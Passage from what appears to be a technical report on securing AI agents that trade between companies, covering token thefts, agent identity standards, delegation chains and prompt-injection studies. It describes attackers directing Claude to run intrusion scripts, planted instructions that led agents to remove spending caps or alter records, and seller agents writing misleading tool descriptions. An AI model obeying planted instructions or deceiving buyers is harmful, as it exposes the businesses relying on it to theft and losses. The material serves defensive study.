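By 2026, criminals were using AI agents for much of this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the developer of Claude, describes attackers who broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's login service, from more than 40 companies' environments in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. According to *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026), the attackers set broad objectives, let Claude write and run the scripts, and told it to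 keep trying other approaches when one failed.

Anthropic could observe how the attackers used its models, so its account of who did the work deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But Anthropic did not name the provider or the customers, so its account is hard to compare with the victims' records. People chose the goal, though the agents had considerable freedom in their methods. The case is therefore evidence of what an agent can do with access to a software provider, but it is little help in judging whether a supplier's ordering agent would exceed its instructions.

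Agents mainly reduce the skilled labour an attack takes. Companies set up their Salesforce accounts differently, with their own record types and field names, and a thief who wanted data from 200 of them once had to work out each set-up. Anthropic writes that AI makes unusual configurations easy to understand. A small company with an odd system can no longer assume that attackers won't bother with it. Agents can also make attacks faster. In another intrusion in the report, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts each morning would often not have seen them until after the attacker had gained control.

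AI agents were also the intruders in October 2026, when Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. A company that builds advanced AI models can still depend on outside vendors for its business software, which leaves it as exposed to their mistakes as any other customer.

### Which controls would have helped

The three thefts through Salesforce integrations are similar enough that we can compare controls across them. The judgements in this table are inferences from the published timelines, because nobody can rerun the attacks.

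| Control | Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Smaller loss |
| Short expiry | Limited help | Would have stopped it | Almost no help |
| Tokens tied to the sender | Would probably have blocked the exports | Would have blocked the requests | Uncertain, because the attackers had code inside Klue's service |
| Removing unused access | No sign that it would have helped | Possible help | Would have closed the way in, but only Klue could do it |
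| Alerts on bulk reading | Up to 12 days' earlier warning | At most three days' | Hours' |

Narrow scopes are the only control here that limits the loss when everything else fails, though they would not have kept anyone out. Software that informs sales staff about competitors may need the names of open deals and the rivals involved, but it probably doesn't need price quotes or the records of an unrelated payment tool. A website chat agent has little use for old support cases unless the company also uses it for support.

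The scopes on the authorisation screen can be too coarse to limit an integration to the data it needs. Microsoft notes that the attackers inherited the privileges of both users and applications, so a token authorised from an administrator's account may reach almost everything. A better method is to create a separate Salesforce user for each integration, give that user access only to the necessary record types and fields, and authorise the connection from that account. Permission to change records should be considered separately. If a partner's agent only needs to look up delivery dates, giving it read-only access prevents a mistaken instruction from causing it to change them.

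**Expiry.** At Gainsight, the attackers' tokens were between two and eight years old, so even a one-year limit would have made all of them useless. Parameswaran acknowledges this and says long-lived tokens were common across the industry because frequent expiry breaks integrations. Customers had replaced many of the tokens over the years, and only about 65 of the 285 (23%) still existed in Gainsight's systems by late November 2025. More may have worked, since replacing a token at the vendor doesn't necessarily cancel the old one at Salesforce.

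Expiry gives much less protection against a thief who acts at once. The Klue attackers used their tokens within about a day, so a 30-day limit would have made no difference. The Drift attackers had refresh tokens, which let them replace expired access tokens. One remedy is a refresh token that works only once. When the vendor uses it, Salesforce issues a new one and rejects the old, so a stolen copy usually stops working within hours. If the thief uses the copy first, the vendor's next attempt fails, which is a warning. Gainsight introduced single-use refresh tokens after its incident and replaces them every few hours.

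Short limits can disrupt normal work. Gainsight later found that Salesforce was ending its connections 30 days after authorisation, even when customers were using them, and that data transfers could pause until someone authorised the connection again. This is a nuisance for a sales report, but if the connection carries stock figures to a supplier that restocks automatically, the supplier may keep shipping based on old figures. The company should therefore know the expiry date in advance and make one person responsible for renewing the authorisation.

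A stolen token is useless to most thieves if it works only for its rightful sender. The simplest way to enforce this is to accept the token only from the vendor's known internet addresses. Gainsight's list of approved addresses helped Salesforce detect the attack, and would have prevented it if Salesforce had rejected requests from other addresses. Salesloft published a list of the addresses that Drift used and told customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. Many of the attackers' requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and blocking unlisted addresses would have stopped those requests.

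In the Klue case, an address limit could have blocked the direct queries to customers' accounts that Huntress and FINRA describe. But the attackers had already added code to Klue's integration service, and Klue says Salesforce's warning concerned activity originating there. An intruder who controls the vendor's service can send requests from an approved address. A stronger method requires the vendor to prove with each request that it holds a secret cryptographic key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. That would protect against a leaked file like the one in the Gainsight case, but not reliably against code running inside the vendor's service, which might be able to use the key too.

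**Unused access.** Klue's forgotten pilot credential is the clearest argument for removing old access. Huntress could not have seen or revoked the credential, and could only have asked Klue whether it reviewed such credentials and how long it kept them. A company has more control over the apps connected to its own systems. Microsoft's security software can list Salesforce apps that have been inactive for 90 days or more, and someone can then ask each app's owner whether to keep it. A 90-day rule needs judgement, because an integration for annual contracts or seasonal goods may be idle for most of the year. Deleting an app's user interface or cancelling the subscription is not enough, since the token may remain valid until someone revokes it.

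**Alerts.** An alert on bulk reading would have had the most time to help in the Drift attack, where the attackers exported data for at least ten days. The threshold should reflect what each integration normally does. For example, if a connection usually reads 300 records an hour (an invented figure), an alert at 3,000 would allow for a busy day and still catch the burst in the Klue illustration within seconds. However, an alert based on volume alone would miss the start of the Drift attack, because a query that counts a company's support cases returns a single number, even if there are a million cases. Microsoft's alerts cover this gap by flagging an app that connects from a new internet address or accesses a type of record it has not used before.

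Some alerts should suspend the connection automatically. If AI agents can copy the tokens of 40 companies in 34 hours, they may finish before the security team reads an alert emailed on Friday evening. Automatic suspension is a sensible default for a connection that only exports sales contacts, because a short false alarm does little harm. It needs more thought for a connection that carries orders, where an interruption can stop deliveries.

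Revoking the token may not remove the attackers. Huntress advises customers to consider also ending all active sessions for the affected services, because cancelling the integration alone may not invalidate access already obtained. It also found that some services had no access logs readily available and that vendors could take hours to supply them. A company should find out before an incident which logs it can read itself and how long each vendor keeps the rest. Gainsight had one year of logs, which was normal for the industry but did not go back far enough to explain a theft that had probably happened two years earlier.

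## Establishing which agent is calling and what it may do

As the Drift theft showed, a valid credential proves little about who is using it, and AI agents add to what a receiving company needs to know. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a supplier to send 400 cases of soup by Friday. Before acting on the request, the supplier needs to establish:

- which company sent it
- which of that company's agents sent it
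- on whose behalf the agent is acting, such as a particular buyer or department
- what that person or department has authorised the agent to do
- whether the authorisation still holds

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether the caller may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates them because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. For example, the soup order could come from the retailer's genuine agent a week after the buyer who set it up left the company.

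### What a certificate or an API key proves

Companies that exchange EDI files over the internet commonly sign them with a certificate, an electronic document that ties a cryptographic key to a name, usually that of the company or its server. If the retailer replaces its ordering software with an AI agent, the new orders can carry the same certificate, and the supplier sees no difference. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agent-identity protocols, describes the same gap in the certificates that secure websites, which don't show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment.

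An API key proves even less, because it works for anyone who has a copy. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. A retailer might use one key for an ordering agent, a stock-reporting agent and an old script. If the supplier issued a separate key for each agent, it could at least block one without blocking the others. But it would still depend on the retailer not to copy a key from one program to another, and the key would not show which employee had asked for the soup.

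The supplier can answer more of its questions from an OAuth token if the companies set the token up for that purpose. The right-hand column below follows the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

| Question | EDI certificate or API key | OAuth token issued to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which company? | Yes, unless someone has stolen the key | Yes, through the agent's registration |
| Which agent? | Only if each agent has its own | The `client_id` field identifies it |
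| On whose behalf? | No | The `sub` field names the user or system |
| With what authority? | Whatever the account allows | The `scope` field lists permissions |
| Does it still hold? | Until someone cancels the certificate or key, or it expires | Until the token expires. The receiver may also be able to ask the issuer whether it is still active |

Even with this token, the scope usually applies to everything the agent does, so permission to place orders doesn't show that anyone wanted a particular order. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that began at Cisco, distinguishes standing authority, which an agent has all the time, from task-bound authority, which covers one piece of work and ends with it. AGNTCY's software can already enforce standing authority. Administrators list the tools an agent may use and mark some as needing a person's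 approval. The software checks the list at every call, so a change takes effect on the next call instead of when the token expires. Task-bound authority is still at the design stage.

Registration is another obstacle, because ordinary OAuth requires someone to register each agent with each partner, then exchange and manage a secret. A company with 10 agents and 40 partners could need 400 registrations. An IETF draft called Client ID Metadata Documents would let an agent use a web address as its identifier. The partner would fetch the agent's public keys from that address, so the companies wouldn't have to exchange a secret in advance.

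### What A2A version 1.0 settles

A2A, the open standard for messages and tasks between agents, is meant for use between companies. Its developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that A2A is used in production. That claim comes from a promoter of the standard, and production use could include agents that talk only to others in the same company.

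Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that accepts requests has an Agent Card, a file that describes it. The card is usually at a fixed address on the company's website, ending in `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The specification's sample card, for a route planner, lists the provider's name, the addresses for requests, the login method and two skills, which are finding a driving route and drawing a map. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect tampering, but the standard doesn't require a signature, and a signature wouldn't show that the agent plans routes well.

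The card describes the agent that answers a request. The caller doesn't need a card and may be an ordinary application, so the supplier can't rely on a card to identify the sender. A2A requires the supplier's agent to authenticate every request, but the caller obtains its credential beforehand by some other means, and that credential may be the same kind of API key that left most of the supplier's questions unanswered.

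The caller sends a message, such as a request to deliver on Friday instead of Monday. The supplier's agent either replies at once or creates a task with its own identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". The caller can follow the task and ask to cancel it, though cancellation may fail if the work is too far along.

No field in the message names the operation the caller wants. AGNTCY points out that the receiving agent has to infer it from the text, so policy software at the boundary can't simply compare it with a list of permitted operations. A question about Friday delivery and an instruction to change the date might differ by only a few words. AGNTCY proposes an extension, which does not yet exist, that would let the caller declare the action it wants and the records it expects to affect. The supplier could use this declaration only to narrow what the caller was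 already allowed to do, since an agent could otherwise gain permissions by claiming them.

Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. Suppose Friday delivery would require air freight at an extra $3,000. The supplier's agent changes the task's status to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. The retailer's agent can then negotiate, refuse, ask an employee or arrange the authorisation itself. If the retailer's agent is working for another agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

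The specification recommends sending the approval credential directly to the agent that needs it, over a separate secure channel, because any agent that relayed it could see it. The supplier's agent may resume work as soon as it has the credential, without another message from the retailer's agent. Unless the retailer's agent is following the task, its records could still show the air freight as awaiting approval after the plane has left.

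A2A standardises the request for approval but not the approval itself. According to AGNTCY, the current working draft of the specification explicitly leaves open what an approval covers, what form it takes, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The draft also forbids agents from assuming that one approval extends to later messages on the same task. If Friday's flight is full, the two companies need their own rule on whether the $3,000 approval covers a Saturday flight.

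### One request through Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a scheme that checks the caller more thoroughly, and they have tested it in simulation. One of their test cases involves two organisations that keep student records, called A and B here. A's agent tells B's agent to mark a student, Sam Rivera, as graduated in B's own records, though B has not authorised A to change them. The scheme is designed to handle the request like this:

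1. Before any request, A and B exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities, the systems that issue certificates to their own agents. They don't need to share anything else.
2. A's agent signs the request with its private key. Its identifier is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the matching public key, so it can't simply adopt another agent's identifier. B checks the signature.
3. B checks the agent's certificate. A's authority must have issued it for one of A's own agents, it must be in date, and B must not have withdrawn its trust in A.
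4. B checks its own agent, which is about to answer. The agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) must match the versions B has approved.
5. B's agent reads the request and tries to change the student's record. Policy software outside the language model checks each read and write. It refuses this one because a request from A may read B's records but not alter them.
6. B records every action it allows in a signed log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries would go unnoticed, however.

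In a run without these checks, B's agent saved the change and reported success. With them on, the request passed the identity, certificate and agent checks, but the policy software blocked the write.

A ban on all writes would block purchase orders, because each order creates a new record in the supplier's system. A supplier would need narrower rules, such as one that lets an agent create orders but not change bank details. ATI has only three policy rules so far, covering writes to another organisation, repeated transactions and bulk reading, and none is this specific.

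Nguyen and Husain have also released software that lets the receiver check the caller's set-up. A's certificate authority records the agent's approved model, tools and prompt, and each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running. A supplier could then notice that a retailer had changed an agent's model since the two companies tested the agent. But the report comes from the caller's computer, so an intruder who controlled that computer could falsify it.

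**The tests.** Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on five language models, using five wordings of each attack and three repetitions, or 75 planned trials per attack. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had failed. The checks raised the overall share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, but the results varied widely:

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
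| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| A caller resubmits a transfer that is already complete | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Notes that the agent reads contain a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

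The perfect scores mostly confirm that the code works as intended. If it refuses every request without a key, it will do so however the request is worded. The scores of 71% and 75% are more informative because they show how a sound rule can miss cases it was meant to catch. For example, the rule against repeated transactions relies on a transaction number, which some models left out.

The checks did not noticeably interfere with ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of normal tasks without ATI and 92% with it. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, so speed is not a serious objection to this kind of scheme.

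The simulation was much simpler than a real link between companies. All the organisations ran in one program, which checked the caller's certificate only where a request first entered the system, not again at the second organisation. The results also come from the test program rather than the released software. The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are well behind current ones. Newer models would probably refuse a different share of the attacks on their own, but that should have less effect on the results of checks that ordinary code performs before a model sees the request.

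### When the request passes through several companies

Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent asks a logistics firm's agent to move 20 pallets from a supplier to a factory. The logistics agent chooses a carrier and asks the carrier's agent for a truck. This is a delegation chain, in which each agent passes part of its task and authority to the next. The permissions might look like this (the details are invented):

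| | Buyer's agent | Logistics firm's agent | Carrier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | All of this month's orders | 20 pallets from one order | The same 20 pallets |
| Destination | Any of the buyer's factories | One factory | The same factory |
| Cost | Up to $20,000 in total | Up to $2,000 | The agreed price of $1,500 |
| Valid until | The end of the month | Friday | Thursday evening |
| May delegate further? | Yes | Yes, to one carrier | No |

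Permissions should stay the same or narrow at each step, and never widen:

carrier's permissions ⊆ logistics firm's permissions ⊆ buyer's permissions

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is also included on its right. If the logistics agent asked for delivery to a different town, the carrier could refuse because the buyer had never authorised that destination. To know this, the carrier would need a reliable way to see what the buyer had authorised.

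The carrier may see only the logistics firm's credential, which works for all of that firm's customers. If the buyer's agent asks to redirect a shipment but gives another customer's shipment number, and the logistics agent passes the request on, the carrier's system accepts it because the logistics firm is allowed to redirect any shipment it has booked. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

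None of the three companies can verify the whole chain with today's standards. The carrier has no contract with the buyer and may be unable to recognise its keys. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared trust anchor, an authority whose certificates all the companies accept. The buyer can't see what the logistics agent told the carrier. The logistics firm deals with both, but it can't see whether an employee of the buyer approved the request or whether the carrier has subcontracted the job.

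There are partial solutions. An OAuth token can list the agents a request has passed through, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method for exchanging one company's token for one that the next company accepts. The carrier's token could then name the buyer's agent. But the logistics firm's server would have vouched for that name, so the carrier would have to trust the firm's account of the earlier steps.

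Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the recipient can check without contacting the issuer. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes using such credentials for A2A's authorisation requests. The carrier could check a statement signed by the buyer even while the buyer's systems were offline, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the buyer as an issuer.

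ATI does not solve the problem either. Its log does not record who delegated to whom. Nguyen and Husain left out delegation tokens because a single program in their simulation could monitor every step, but no such program exists between three separate companies.

Withdrawing authority is also difficult. If the manufacturer cancels on Wednesday, the carrier has to find out before the truck leaves. Kasselman and colleagues describe a system of notices about revoked or reduced access, and require anyone who receives a notice to stop relying on the old permission. But subscribing is optional, so one company that hasn't subscribed can leave everyone after it in the chain with outdated permissions.

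For now, companies can bypass the chain for the most sensitive actions. The carrier could create a secret code for each shipment, send it directly to the customer who owns the goods, and refuse to change the destination without it. The mistaken redirection would then fail, because the buyer's agent would not have the other customer's code.

### Drafts at the IETF and guidance from NIST

The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but an Internet-Draft is a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors update or replace it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest of those described here. WIMSE, an IETF working group on software identity, has adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal and may never become a standard.

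Companies can already follow much of its advice, because it mainly combines existing standards. Each agent gets one unique identifier and short-lived credentials, preferably tied to a cryptographic key. The software around the language model attaches the credentials to requests. The model itself must never have access to them, so that planted text can't trick it into revealing them. The server that controls access has to issue permission for an action, and clicking "approve" in an agent's chat window is not enough.

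Three drafts from individual authors deal more directly with chains of companies:

- King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, address trust between agents in different organisations. Their March version expired on 16 September 2026.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated to whom. Their May version expired on 19 November.
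- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine identity across companies, evidence of a user's consent and delegation over several steps. Their July version runs until 7 January 2027.

On 15 September, the US standards institute issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those for APIs. They are relevant to thefts like the one at Drift, but they are not a standard for agent identity.

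NIST has begun a series of blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. These posts may indicate where NIST is heading, but they are not standards, and a company can't certify a product against them. If a vendor advertises "standards-based" agent identity, a buyer should ask which parts rest on finished standards such as OAuth, which rest on drafts, and which versions the product uses.

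### A genuine agent with a harmful order

If the retailer's own agent had made the error in the earlier example, even perfect identity checks would not have stopped the false stock report. The right agent at the right company would have reported 70 units instead of 700, acting for the department that manages the stock and with current permission to send reports. The supplier would have shipped the retailer 930 unwanted units.

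Planted instructions get past identity checks for a similar reason. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the agent that read the hidden instruction had a genuine key, a valid certificate and the approved model and system prompt, but none of those checks examined the data that contained the instruction. The outcome depended on the model, with two of the five never resisting the attack and another resisting it in 93% of trials.

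Knowing which agent sent the false reports does help to limit the damage once someone notices them. The supplier can hold that agent's messages and keep accepting orders from the retailer's other agents.

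## Handling partner text that an AI agent will read

Many business documents include free text, such as the notes on a purchase order, the remarks on an invoice or the description in a product listing. Support tickets and agents' messages are mostly free text. Conventional software stores or prints this text without interpreting it, so a note on an order changes nothing until a person reads it. But a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the two. Once an agent reads the note, anything the partner wrote in it can affect what the agent does.

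Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker doesn't need a login to the victim's systems, only a way to get text into something the agent will read. In a business-to-business integration, the attacker could be the partner, one of its employees, or an outsider whose words the partner passes on, such as a shopper whose complaint a retailer forwards to the manufacturer.

A filter that looks for commands is a poor defence, because ordinary business text is full of them ("deliver to the rear entrance"). *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, proposes a better test: text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In the paper's example, a buyer complains about a damaged item and the order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer could demand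 the larger sum, which would look like an instruction. The buyer could also invent a policy that adds $175 for repairs, or state that $1,074.99 is the authorised amount, and neither of these would look like an instruction.

A different problem arises when a source lies about something it is entitled to report, such as how many cases a supplier shipped. Zhang and colleagues call this misinformation, and detecting it usually requires independent evidence.

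### The Magentic Marketplace experiment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simulated market that a mostly Microsoft team built to study how AI agents buy from one another. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, trading in either Mexican food or contractors' services.

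To test manipulation, the researchers changed the descriptions that businesses gave of themselves. They list six strategies, but one is an honest description for comparison. The other five were:

- false awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- frightening claims about competitors
- a planted instruction to choose this business
- a stronger planted instruction, which used a fake emergency to warn agents away from competitors

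The effect depended heavily on the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of the five manipulations. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, manipulative businesses typically averaged fewer than 1.0 payments out of a possible 3.0, although the stronger injection raised Gemini's figure to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulator after a prompt injection. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews.

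Honest businesses could also lose because their proposals arrived later. Agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. But several of the stronger models showed little preference for the business listed first in search results. A company could therefore hold all suppliers' quotes until a deadline and show them to its agent together.

Newer models have superseded all of these, so the payment figures don't describe current agents. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two later models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as buyers in a market of real data-collection tools. Ten tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and ten others competed to answer questions about Instagram accounts. The researchers had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer each question. AI agents wrote the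 tools' descriptions solely to get their own tools selected more often.

All five seller models began writing descriptions that listed data their tools did not reliably return. With four of the models, buyers still usually picked a tool that worked. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, the sellers copied one another until all the descriptions sounded alike. The buyers' success on the Amazon questions then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. No one had planted an instruction, so an injection filter would have found nothing. The buyers saw only the descriptions, whereas a real purchasing agent could also use its company's records of each supplier's performance.

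### Newer tests with business documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested injections on the kinds of documents that companies exchange, including supplier quotes, safety data sheets and shipping manifests. Five models had to turn each document into a structured record, and 65.1% of 3,000 injections succeeded. That average is a poor guide to any one product because the success rate was above 80% for three small open models, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives inconsistently. Half the trials put the injected instruction directly in the prompt, where a partner normally can't write. When it was inside the document, the rate across all five models was 57.0%.

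False information was the hardest attack to stop. The Claude model never followed an instruction to override its task, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o accepted it in every trial. In one procurement test, Claude detected an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent and kept the real total of $11,040. In another, it flagged a suspicious passage but copied the confidential reference number from that passage into its warning. A company that forwards such warnings to a partner could leak the confidential information in them.

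Simple attacks can work. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), people trying to trick models often put their instruction at the bottom of a plausible invoice, where it looked like an ordinary follow-up task. This worked on several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which often resisted more complicated attempts.

Attacks can also target the limits on an agent's spending. *I-HITL* (2026) tested ten models that could spend money, and planted instructions led seven of them to remove their spending cap at least once. None of the attacks worked on the Claude models. After seeing the results, the payments company Circle updated its documentation to warn against giving such agents access to email. This is sensible because anyone can send an email.

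Choosing a resistant model helps, but upgrading does not guarantee more resistance. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A company should therefore repeat its own injection tests whenever it changes the model behind an agent.

### How an instruction could pass between companies

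Suppose a supplier's quality certificate contains a planted instruction. The buyer's agent summarises the certificate in a delivery file and copies the instruction along with the facts. A logistics firm's agent then reads the file, which comes from a genuine customer, and repeats the text in its booking with a carrier that has never heard of the supplier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains the underlying problem, which is that one agent's output becomes another's input.

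An instruction in partner text spreads from agent to agent only if each agent keeps it and writes it into something another agent reads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this kind of spread in simulated workplaces and households where everyone had a separate AI assistant. The assistants could not contact one another, but their users exchanged documents, and one document contained a self-spreading instruction. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached the second assistant in the chain in 57% of runs and the fourth in 24%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 93% and 76%.

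These rates depended on conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model and needed 4,002 development runs to find one that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. Every assistant in a simulation also used the same model, whereas a chain of companies would probably use several. The assistants could also send documents to an outside service that restored the instruction whenever it was garbled.

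*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found less cause for alarm. The researchers placed one agent with a contagious idea in a team of six and checked whether the others adopted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt an idea about AI supremacy, though harmless ideas spread more easily. Few ideas spread through an intermediate agent to the rest of the team. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped almost all spread, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". Companies should add such a warning because it is easy to do, but it may be less effective against an attack tuned over thousands of runs.

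Attempts at this kind of manipulation have already occurred outside simulations, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports 506 prompt injection attacks in 72 hours. Roughly 2% of the 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments they collected contained an attempt. The count doesn't show how many attempts worked. One malicious actor made 61% of the attempts to get agents to call APIs.

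A private business link differs from Moltbook mainly in who can write on it. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* describes a platform without human moderation, where people had told the most hostile agents to behave that way. A supplier has a contract, a known identity and future orders to lose, so Moltbook's 2% would be a bad estimate for its messages. Moltbook is a closer comparison when a partner passes on text from strangers, such as customer complaints or product reviews.

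Social engineering, which works through deception or pressure, may be a more common form of manipulation than prompt injection. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a nine-day study of Moltbook, classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection.

### When both companies are honest

Two agents can misunderstand each other even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Suppose a buyer's order lists Friday 11 December as the "deadline". The buyer means that the goods must reach its factory by then, but the supplier's agent takes it as the date they must leave the warehouse, so the truck arrives on Monday. Similarly, a buyer's agent might use the word "authorised" once a manager has approved the budget, while the supplier takes it as permission to start cutting steel.

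An injection filter can't prevent an agent from misreading an ambiguous term like "deadline", because there is no attack to detect. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define such terms in their agreement. Clearer field names also help, since "arrive by" with a time zone leaves less room for error than "deadline".

Agents should also ask for missing information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes on a plain-text travel request that omits the departure airport and seat class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the two empty fields would have prompted a question.

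A form doesn't solve the deadline problem, since that field was filled in. The supplier's agent could instead reply that the goods will leave on Friday and arrive on Monday. The buyer's software could then compare the arrival date with the date the factory needs the goods. This adds a message and perhaps a short delay to each order. Joint tests can reveal other differences before the companies start trading.

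### Five controls and their costs

Even resistant models accept some false information, so a company also needs to limit the effects partner text can have after a model reads it.

The simplest control is to replace free text with fixed fields. If an order can contain only product codes, quantities, dates and a delivery code from an agreed list, there is nowhere to write an instruction. Ordinary software has to enforce the format. Watson and colleagues gave their models a format that prohibited extra fields, but instructions to break it succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task. A program that rejected any record with extra fields would have caught violations of that rule.

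Fixed fields lose any information that doesn't fit them, and they make no use of an agent's ability to read emails and attachments. A supplier with an unusual problem also needs somewhere to explain it. One compromise is a notes field that only a person sees, though reading it takes staff time.

**Separating reading from acting.** When a model has to read free text, the company can use one model to read and another to act. The reading model has no tools, credentials or access to other records. It turns a supplier's email into a few fields, such as the order number, the quantity available and the new delivery date. Ordinary software checks those fields before passing them to the agent that can change the order. A planted instruction might still fool the reading model, but the worst result would be a wrong value in a field.

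Reid and colleagues describe a looser version, in which the reading model paraphrases the text. A paraphrase preserves more of the meaning but could repeat the planted instruction in new words. Fixed fields are safer, though they lose nuance. If a supplier writes that 60 cases will "probably" be ready, the acting agent may receive only the number 60. The company also pays for a second model to process each message.

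**Source labels.** Software can label each value with its source and limit how values from each source may be used. For example, it might accept a bank account number only from the approved supplier record, even if an invoice lists a different one. When an agent copies a value into another document, the label has to go with it.

CaMeL works this way. Zhang and colleagues compared it with six other defences on five models in 90 simulated cases, including some in which a vendor or client planted text in a company's shared workspace.

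| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, removal only | Deletes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full version | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
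| Progent | Restricts the agent's actions with rules written by a model | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires supporting evidence for each change | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks the source of each value | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed only 13% of its tasks, which makes it useless for most purposes. Some attacks probably failed only because the agent did so little. An agent that processes thousands of similar invoices should complete a larger share of its tasks, since the company can write precise rules for that one job, but the benchmark did not test this.

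Restricting the agent's actions, as Progent does, barely reduced the attacks' success, because an excessive refund uses the same tool as a correct one. Deleting suspected injections was the best compromise. It cut the success rate of direct attempts to change the agent's goal from 15.0% to 2.4%, but false statements about the current situation still worked 12.1% of the time.

An easier measure is to tell the agent which record decides each question. The user's request named that record in every case in the Amazon benchmark. In the two models that researchers examined, agents cited the deciding record in about 99% of the cases where they openly resisted an attack. But attacks still succeeded 17.0% of the time with this help and no other defences, so it is not enough by itself.

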